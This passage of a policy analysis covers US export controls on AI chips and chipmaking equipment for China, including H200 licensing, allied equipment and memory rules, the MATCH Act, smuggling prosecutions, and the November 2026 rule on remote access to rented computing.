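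The condition on US orders is hard to verify. Advanced foundry lines are full and memory is scarce, so almost any chip made for China uses something an American buyer would like. BIS mentions foundry capacity but not memory. Suppose Nvidia puts scarce HBM3E stacks into H200s for China, and AMD cannot deliver to an American customer because it has no memory. Nvidia has not delayed any of its own US orders and may not have taken foundry capacity from anyone, so it could meet the conditions even though an American buyer did not get its chips.

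The H200s have to travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then to China. The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, and a shipment directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

### A licence as a quota, a tax and a bargaining counter

A licence covers a specific quantity, so BIS can limit how many chips a country gets without banning them. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. BIS had not necessarily refused the rest, since some applications may still have been under review.

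Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026 covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under the 50% cap, exporting all 879,000 chips would require US shipments of at least 1.76 million chips of the same models. Exporting everything the companies requested would require at least 6.8 million. These figures treat the two models as equal, although the MI325X has a higher TPP. The cap alone could therefore have ruled out many of the applications.

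Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies that it says have links to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. But being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself prevent a company from getting an export licence. That list is separate from the Entity List, and BIS applies its own definition of a military end user.

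Slow processing can restrict exports too. BIS lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and Tom's Hardware blamed processing delays for the lack of H200 sales in the months after the policy changed. China's reluctance to import the chips later turned out to be a major obstacle, so the delays were at most part of the reason.

The government can also use licences to raise money. It takes 25% of the value of each H200 sold to China, collected as an import duty when the chips arrive in the United States for inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Sending the chips through the United States probably has a legal purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most of BIS's powers, forbids fees for licence applications. The earlier plan to take 15% of H20 revenue looked open to legal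 challenge on both grounds, whereas a duty on chips arriving from Taiwan is formally a tax on imports.

The duty gives the government a share of revenue that it would otherwise ask companies to give up. In theory, this could tempt it to approve sales that it should refuse for security reasons. So far, the amounts seem too small to be a major influence. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 were $2.4 billion, and a 25% duty on that is $600 million.

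Most of the value of a scarce chip goes to someone other than its maker. In December 2025, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a module of eight H200s for 1.4 million yuan, or about $25,000 per chip, according to HK01's *NVIDIA首批H200晶片明年2月交付中國廠商 總值或高達140億元* (2025). By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s. A server contains other components, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but those components cannot explain most of the gap. Whoever can get an H200 into China at the official price can make a large profit by reselling it, which creates a strong incentive to smuggle.

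Finally, governments can trade licences for something else. Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes the licensing arrangement as an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Their wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026), and China has threatened countermeasures over the newest US chip restrictions.

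Licences suit this kind of bargaining because the president can change the policy quickly. BIS issued the January 2026 rule without a public comment period, and it took effect on the day of publication. But an offer that the United States can withdraw just as quickly is worth less to China, which saw the policy on the H20 change twice in 2025. Congress could make the policy more predictable by writing restrictions into law, though the president would then have less to offer.

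### What reached China

Approval led to few deliveries for most of 2026. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said there had been "very few shipments", according to the South China Morning Post.

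China began to let in some of the chips that summer under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tencent's approval for 150,000 chips suggests that some allowances were larger.

The best measure of licensed sales is the $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October, which was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $25,000 each, that would be roughly 100,000 H200s, or 11% of the chips approved by May. The number could be lower if Nvidia raised its prices to cover the duty.

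CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* gives a much larger number, about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter. One person said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the stockpiled chips should already have needed licences to get there.

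The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's results. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported. Nvidia may not have counted them as sold yet, perhaps because the customers had not accepted delivery. Some could have come from other sellers without a licence, or the sources could be wrong. The number of H200s working in mainland data centres under US licences is probably in the tens of thousands.

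Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but did not explain why. Its forecast for the following quarter includes no such sales. The company had also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips there, but the US administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies are also ordering weaker chips that comply with the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October, although the $35 billion counts orders rather than deliveries. The limits apply to each chip, not to the chips' combined performance. If each card had a TPP of 2,400, 3 million of them would have the combined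 TPP of about 450,000 H200s, but they would be much harder to use together to train one large model.

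## Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, and the allies they need

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can ask a Chinese foundry to make something similar, so the United States also restricts the machines and memory needed to do this. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies make much of this equipment and memory, and some of them earn a lot in China. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. By comparison, Nvidia's licensed chips for China brought in only about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to October.

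### Why machines are easier to control than chips

Toolmakers produce chipmaking machines in small lots. The machines are heavy and difficult to transport, install and maintain, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anyone who smuggled one into China would still need someone to get it working.

Denying China a chipmaking machine also has a longer effect than denying it a chip. A smuggled chip wears out or goes out of date within a few years, whereas lacking a machine limits what China's factories can make for much longer. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses this argument to support tighter equipment controls.

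The same durability helps China with the machines it already has. A lithography machine can run for decades if somebody maintains it, so a ban on new sales leaves existing production alone. Restrictions on servicing are meant to close that gap. ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep engineers at their customers' plants full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think that China's advanced machines would all stop working within a year without this help, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

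ChinaTalk also gives good reasons to doubt it. Most of the engineers are Chinese and were hired in China, so they could stay and work for the plants directly. Parts are a bigger problem. The lasers in DUV machines need regular replacement, and they usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The Chinese firm Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply some, and unofficial vendors sell copies of many other parts.

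Experience since 2022 partly supports the doubters. American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's most advanced plants in October 2022, and SMIC still made a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei in 2023. But SMIC kept its Dutch and Japanese engineers. If they left too, output would most likely fall gradually as machines broke down and plants stripped some for parts to repair others.

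### What each country restricts

A chip factory needs several kinds of machine. Deposition machines add thin films to the wafer, lithography machines print the pattern, etching machines cut it into the film, and measuring tools check the result. The best DUV lithography machines use immersion, a technique that puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to help print finer lines.

| Item | Main suppliers | Restrictions on China as of early December 2026 |
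|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | The Netherlands has never allowed a delivery |
| Newer immersion DUV | ASML, Nikon | The Netherlands and Japan have required licences since 2023 |
| Older immersion DUV | ASML, Nikon | The Netherlands has required licences for some models since 2024, but sales continue |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | The United States and Japan require licences for listed types; the United States also restricts sales to advanced plants |
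| Measuring tools | KLA and others | The United States requires licences for many, and the Netherlands and Japan for some |
| Servicing at advanced plants | All toolmakers | American companies may not do it without a licence; ASML and Tokyo Electron may |

In 2018 the United States began working with the Netherlands to block EUV sales. In October 2022 it restricted many other machines on its own, and in 2023 it agreed with the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules. The rules still differ, because BIS restricts sales to particular companies and plants, while Dutch and Japanese licensing depends mainly on the type of machine. Japanese law gives the government much less power to single out a foreign customer, according to AI Frontiers. A machine that isn't on Japan's list can therefore go to a plant that makes AI chips.

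In December 2024, BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines that contain a chip made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so in principle the rule reaches the whole industry outside China. But BIS exempted companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls. It has not substantively changed the equipment rules since.

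### The memory limits of December 2024

BIS issued its limits on HBM at the same time. A stack needs a licence if its memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth in gigabytes a second divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. An HBM3 stack, the kind used in the H100, can transfer 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 120 square millimetres, so its density is nearly 7. The limit covers every generation of HBM that the leading companies were making.

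The foreign direct product rule also applies to these memory stacks, so Samsung and SK Hynix need a BIS licence to ship them from South Korea to China. South Korea did not have to pass a similar law first, so BIS needed an ally's legislation much less here than it does for servicing by ASML.

AI Frontiers found several gaps in the limits. One is that the limits cover separate memory stacks but not memory already attached to a processor. SemiAnalysis thinks Taiwanese companies have stopped using this gap to ship loosely attached Samsung stacks, judging by the companies' revenues, which have returned to normal.

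Licensed AI chips are now a potentially larger source of foreign memory. Each H200 has six HBM3E stacks and each MI325X has eight. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 would bring in more than 5 million stacks, all faster than the memory Chinese buyers stockpiled in 2024. Few of those chips seem to have reached mainland data centres, and it would make little sense to take an H200 apart for its memory. But a Chinese company that can buy H200s has less need for separate stacks to put in Chinese chips.

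The limits also leave China room to make its own HBM. BIS did not restrict the equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins memory dies directly to make a shorter stack. Future generations of HBM will probably need this technique. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List that month but left out CXMT, the Chinese company best placed to produce HBM. Japan had lobbied hard against including CXMT because Tokyo Electron depended heavily on Chinese customers.

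### Why buyers get there first

US officials had signalled controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for nine months before they published the rule, and Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time. Another 7 million bought in the final month brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

Huawei's chip shipments give a rough estimate of how long its stockpile of memory stacks could last. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman. If shipments in the second half of 2025 were about midway between those figures, and every chip used eight stacks, Huawei would have needed about 10 million stacks from the start of 2025 to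 mid-2026. At the early 2026 rate, the stockpile would then run out in the autumn. It may last longer, because some Huawei chips use fewer stacks or Chinese memory. Either way, the limits probably had little effect on Huawei's production for well over a year.

Governments find it hard to prevent stockpiling before controls take effect because they need time to consult allies, hear from companies and draft the rules, and buyers can learn of the plans from the news in the meantime. BIS can act without notice, as it did when it sent Nvidia a letter about the H20. But allies then learn of a policy at about the same time as China, and are less likely to help enforce it. AI Frontiers recommends acting quickly even if some allies are unhappy. That seems right for memory, which the United States can control through its own rules and which buyers can stockpile in weeks. The argument is weaker for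 machines, because the United States needs allied help to control them and toolmakers can build only a limited number in a few months.

However, Chinese companies can stockpile machines too. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, partly because Chinese customers wanted machines before the rules tightened. By one estimate cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has bought enough equipment to expand its HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

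### Who pays for a joint ban

Each ally that restricts sales loses business, while all of them share any security benefit. Suppose three countries each sell China $3 billion of interchangeable etching machines a year. Each country values a complete cut-off at $5 billion a year, but a partial one is worth nothing because the remaining sellers would supply more. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with no restrictions, counting every lost sale at its full value.

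| Number of countries that restrict sales | Each country that restricts | Each country that keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$3 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 2 | −$3 billion | +$6 billion |
| 3 | +$2 billion | – |

All three countries are better off with a joint ban than without one. But each does better by continuing to sell, whatever the other two do. If the other two restrict sales, for example, it gains $2 billion by joining them and $6 billion by taking over their sales.

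EUV machines raise a different problem because only the Netherlands can sell them. It can cut China off by itself, and no other country can undercut it. But if one country made all $9 billion of the sales, refusing to sell would lose it $9 billion and bring it a benefit of only $5 billion, even though the three countries together would gain $15 billion. The other two could pay it to refuse and still come out ahead.

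The threat of a penalty can replace a payment. In the etching example, if each country faced a penalty above $4.5 billion a year for continuing to sell, it would do better to restrict sales, whatever the others did.

Toolmakers' sales show how much is at stake, though they are poor evidence of who has undercut whom.

| Toolmaker | Share of sales from China, 2022 | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
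| ASML | 14% | 36% | 29% in 2025, about 20% expected in 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | About a quarter | 50% (April–June) | 27% (January–March 2026) |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 37% | 30% (fiscal 2025) |
| Lam Research | 31% | 42% | 34% (fiscal 2025) |

The figures for the American companies, and ASML's for 2022 and 2024, come from the companies' annual reports. The dated figures for Tokyo Electron come from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei Asia, as relayed by the Chinese state outlet Global Times in *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*.

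All four shares, American, Dutch and Japanese, rose until 2024 because Chinese factories were buying equipment of every kind, much of it for older chips that nobody restricts. If Dutch and Japanese companies had mainly taken business from American ones, the American shares should have fallen while the others rose. All four have fallen since 2024. Nikkei Asia attributed the Japanese decline to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers, so Japan is losing sales that its own rules would have allowed.

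The allies' advantage is clearer in servicing, since ASML and Tokyo Electron can do work at advanced plants that Applied Materials and Lam cannot. ChinaTalk says servicing brings in as much as 25% of a company's income. That seems too high, because ASML's entire Chinese business, including new machines, accounts for only about 20% of its sales this year.

### CoCom and the Toshiba machines

The United States and its allies faced the same problem during the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. But CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the rules under its own laws.

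Members also disagreed about how strict to be. For several years CoCom restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted to trade with China, dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and other allies soon did the same. The United States kept its own embargo, but it could no longer stop China from buying those goods elsewhere.

Companies, not governments, committed the best-known violation of CoCom's rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company partly owned by Toshiba, sold a Soviet shipyard eight large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described much simpler machines that CoCom allowed. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, after all the machines had arrived,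 but the public didn't learn of it until 1987.

American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to detect. The damage is hard to measure because the submarines were already getting quieter and Soviet spies had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Norwegian police also found that companies in other member countries had made similar sales. Congress still barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and Japan increased its penalties and hired more inspectors.

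The case shows that large machines can get past export controls if the exporter lies and the government does not check. ASML's customers would find this harder today, because ASML's engineers have to install its advanced lithography machines. Congress was also punishing companies that had broken rules their own governments had accepted, so Washington has a weaker argument for punishing ASML when it services machines as Dutch law allows.

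CSIS rejects the Cold War comparison for semiconductors because the technologies restricted then were often large and slow to change, and because the United States sold the Soviet Union little except grain. The argument about size applies to chips but hardly to chipmaking machines, which are large, like Toshiba's milling machines. The difference in trade is more serious, because China is one of the main customers of the West's most important toolmakers and the Soviet Union never was.

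CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, adds items to its list only by consensus, and gives members no veto over each other's sales. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* claims that the Netherlands and Japan cannot restrict goods outside that list. This seems wrong, because both countries restricted chipmaking machines under their own laws in 2023 without waiting for Wassenaar to list them. But they did so through negotiations with Washington, and BIS has since lost many of the experts who negotiated for it.

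### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress want to replace that negotiation with a deadline. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would require US officials to ask allies for equivalent controls and to impose American controls on the allies' companies if the allies missed the deadline.

The bill has two main parts. One would restrict certain machines for every customer in China. These include immersion DUV machines of the kind that SMIC uses to make 7-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Sponsors dropped a similar restriction on cryogenic etching machines, which work at very low temperatures. The other part would restrict nearly all equipment for particular plants. The original bill named five companies: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, the foundry Hua Hong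 and the flash-memory maker YMTC.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out a later version of the bill. It exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, which would protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there. It also covers Chinese toolmakers, so that they could not easily buy foreign components for competing machines. Servicing, defined broadly enough to include remote software updates and training, would require a licence. ChinaTalk expected the bill to make the controls almost permanent, but under this version the whole law would expire after five years.

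The House substitute would give allies 240 days to comply, with a possible 60-day extension. The Senate version would give them 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall between the end of May and late October 2027, depending on the version and any extension. By then, Chinese companies would have had 14 to 19 months since the bill's introduction to buy machines. The House text refers explicitly to this risk and would require officials who wanted an extension to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

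There is little sign of a rush so far. ASML's total sales would have to grow by about 45% this year for its sales in China to stay level while China's share fell from 29% to 20%.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this makes the MATCH Act much more likely to become law, although this year's defence bill still has to pass. Congress had not yet released the final text, but negotiators reportedly replaced a ban on servicing with a requirement to get US permission for it.

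The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November that he wanted to stop the bill from passing. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* (Global Times) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France has also supported the Dutch position.

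IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the Dutch company's sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which is probably close to everything it sells in China. CNAS thinks the loss is manageable because demand for AI chips is creating many orders elsewhere. But it concedes that Washington is asking allies to give up Chinese revenue while American companies may still sell some advanced AI chips there. The United States has approved the sale of 879,000 of these chips, which makes the Dutch harder to persuade.

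ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's own toolmaking. CNAS replies that Chinese engineers already learn from the foreign machines and service staff in their factories. Both effects are plausible, and the balance probably differs by machine, since Chinese companies are much closer to replacing foreign etching machines than foreign lithography machines. CSIS raises a more immediate concern, that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would reduce the world's supply of ordinary memory during a severe shortage.

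If the Dutch refused to comply, Washington could fine ASML or cut it off from American technology. After Congress tightened controls on satellite technology in 1998, foreign satellite makers designed American parts out of their satellites. ASML could not easily do the same with its machines, because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the House text would cover a machine with any American content. But a threat to cut ASML off completely is hard to believe, because TSMC and Intel would then be unable to get new EUV machines, which Nvidia's chips depend on.

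Jetten has a similar problem. After his cabinet wrote to Congress, he would not rule out using ASML's position as leverage, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. But withholding machines from American chipmakers would deprive ASML of some of its best customers, so a quarrel over smaller penalties is more likely.

The change to the servicing rules also leaves the US administration much discretion. BIS could refuse every request to service a restricted machine, or approve most of them to avoid a fight with the Netherlands and Japan. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce little more than the law requires.

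## Smuggling, front companies and rented computing

Export controls work only if the seller knows who will use a chip and tells the truth about it. Some Chinese companies have got round the controls by buying servers from dealers who allegedly lied about the destination, and Huawei obtained processors that TSMC had made for another customer. Many others rent chips in data centres abroad, which was largely legal until BIS changed its rules in November 2026.

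### Servers resold to China

The largest smuggling case so far involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use and then sent them on to buyers in China.

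That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, the figure most reports quote. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for exports to Southeast Asia from mid-May. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Liaw allegedly wrote in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The administration then dropped the rule, so its main effect on this customer may have been to speed up shipments.

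Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. The company says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

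In a smaller case, a federal indictment of 29 September accuses Greg Lui, who owns the Los Angeles-area dealer Earthmade Computer, of sending more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). He allegedly told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment (*California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

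The Earthmade indictment alleges that Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. If each server held the usual eight chips, the sums in the two cases would buy about 8,500 chips ($300 million) and 71,000 chips ($2.5 billion) at that price. The number in the Super Micro case is probably lower, because some of those servers contained B200s, which cost more than H100s but have over twice the processing performance.

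The third investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are examining whether some of these chips went to China. On 24 November, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). BIS needs less evidence for a listing than prosecutors need for a conviction. Megaspeed has said that it follows US export rules, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to think the chips had left.

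In response, Malaysia's investment ministry had data centre operators told not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of the seven companies. A US listing alone would mainly have stopped the companies from buying more chips, but Malaysia can also make it hard for them to use the ones they have.

### Chips made for a front customer

A foundry's chips can reach a company it no longer supplies, even though foundries see each customer's design and should therefore be hard to deceive. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor die from TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

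CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis estimates 2.9 million. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for 1 to 1.45 million chips, before losses. Those chips would need 8 to 12 million memory stacks, slightly fewer than the 13 million that Chinese buyers got from Samsung before the limits on memory. Huawei therefore seems to have stockpiled processors and memory in roughly matching amounts.

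This was probably a much bigger leak than any of the server cases. On paper, a 910C has about four fifths of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). CSIS thought that about a quarter of the chips would be lost in packaging. After that loss, and using the lower estimate of 2 million dies, Huawei would have processing power equal to about 600,000 H100s, several times what the Super Micro servers could have provided, even allowing for the faster B200s. This comparison somewhat overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips, because developers find its software harder to use than Nvidia's.

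TSMC has said that it obeys the law and has not knowingly supplied Huawei since September 2020. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A large fine would give foundries a reason to examine designs more closely, but they also need to know what to look for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any processor made on an advanced process was a restricted data-centre chip, unless they had specific grounds not to. For example, the bureau might have approved the designer, or the designer might be "authorized", a status for companies from Taiwan and close US allies. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors,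 compared with 54 billion in Nvidia's A100.

The transistor test is useful because a foundry can apply it without knowing who really owns the customer. But BIS has now removed it for designers from China, from the other countries that already needed licences for AI chips, and from the five countries it added in November 2026. A Chinese designer that BIS has not approved faces the presumption for every advanced processor, including those far too small to be much use for AI. If this rule had applied earlier, TSMC would have needed permission to supply Sophgo whether or not it suspected a link to Huawei.

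The rule also affects designers not suspected of helping China. Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized, and those that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Renting instead of buying

A company that rents GPUs in Malaysia never takes possession of them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the user any hardware, software or technology.

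The 2023 headquarters test made the rules less clear because it covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company is "for" that company, and most of the industry assumed it was not. In May 2025, BIS warned US companies to take steps to keep customers from training Chinese AI models on American chips. But Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* reports that several intermediaries usually stood between the chipmaker and the user, so it was hard to tell whether anyone had broken a rule.

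Chinese companies used the opportunity openly. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia, usually under leases with data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. Such training had grown steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. One Singapore operator called it "an obvious choice" and "all legally compliant".

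Renting has drawbacks for the customer. Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to train models on a local client's data in China. They can also lose access to rented chips if the lease ends or the law changes. DeepSeek had bought many Nvidia chips before the bans and was reportedly still training in China.

Chinese companies can legally rent chips abroad, which also makes it hard to infer smuggling from the chips they use. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

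### How much computing each route provides

In the best-known estimate of rented computing, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected in October 2026 that remote access to data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* adds that about three quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. That would be about 18% of China's total. The institute made its projection before the November rule, so its 2027 figure is probably best treated as an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

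Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers start from the cases that journalists and investigators have found and guess how many others there are.

The Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts and company filings, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in about three months after the H20 restriction. At the Earthmade price per chip, that would be roughly 28,000 chips, or about 115,000 a year, close to the CNAS median. The true total was probably well above that minimum, since prosecutors now allege that one scheme moved $510 million of servers in three weeks of the same spring.

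| Route | Estimate | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smuggled chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 | 2024 | CNAS, from reported cases and assumptions about the rest |
| Super Micro case | $2.5 billion of servers, at most about 71,000 chips | 2024–2025 | Department of Justice; number of chips inferred from price |
| Earthmade case | Over $300 million of servers, about 8,500 chips | 2023–2024 | Kovar; number of chips inferred from price |
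| TSMC dies in Huawei chips | 2 million to 2.9 million dies | Until 2024 | CSIS, SemiAnalysis |
| Rented computing abroad | 24% of China's capacity | End of 2026 | Institute for Progress projection |

The first four rows count hardware obtained over a period, while the last measures a share of capacity at one moment, so they should not be added together. The rows also differ in what the US government can still do about them, because it has little hope of recovering chips already in China but can make foreign data centres stop renting out their chips.

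### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule on remote access on 19 November, and it took effect that day. Unusually, BIS states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

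Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips those companies can access. A group of 758 H100s would exceed the limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s or five 72-chip GB200 racks would too.

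An analyst at S&P, quoted in Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, estimates that the limit is equivalent to about one megawatt of power, which would bring most data centres under the rule. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice the limit each year without a licence. The Malaysian data centre that Mint described had rented about 300 servers to one Chinese developer. If each server had eight H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) was about 38 million, over three times the limit.

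A smaller rental can still be useful. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model. Training it on the 757 chips that fit under the limit would take about five months, instead of the two months it took on 2,048 chips. That is slow for a company trying to keep up with American rivals, but hardly prohibitive for a model of V3's size.

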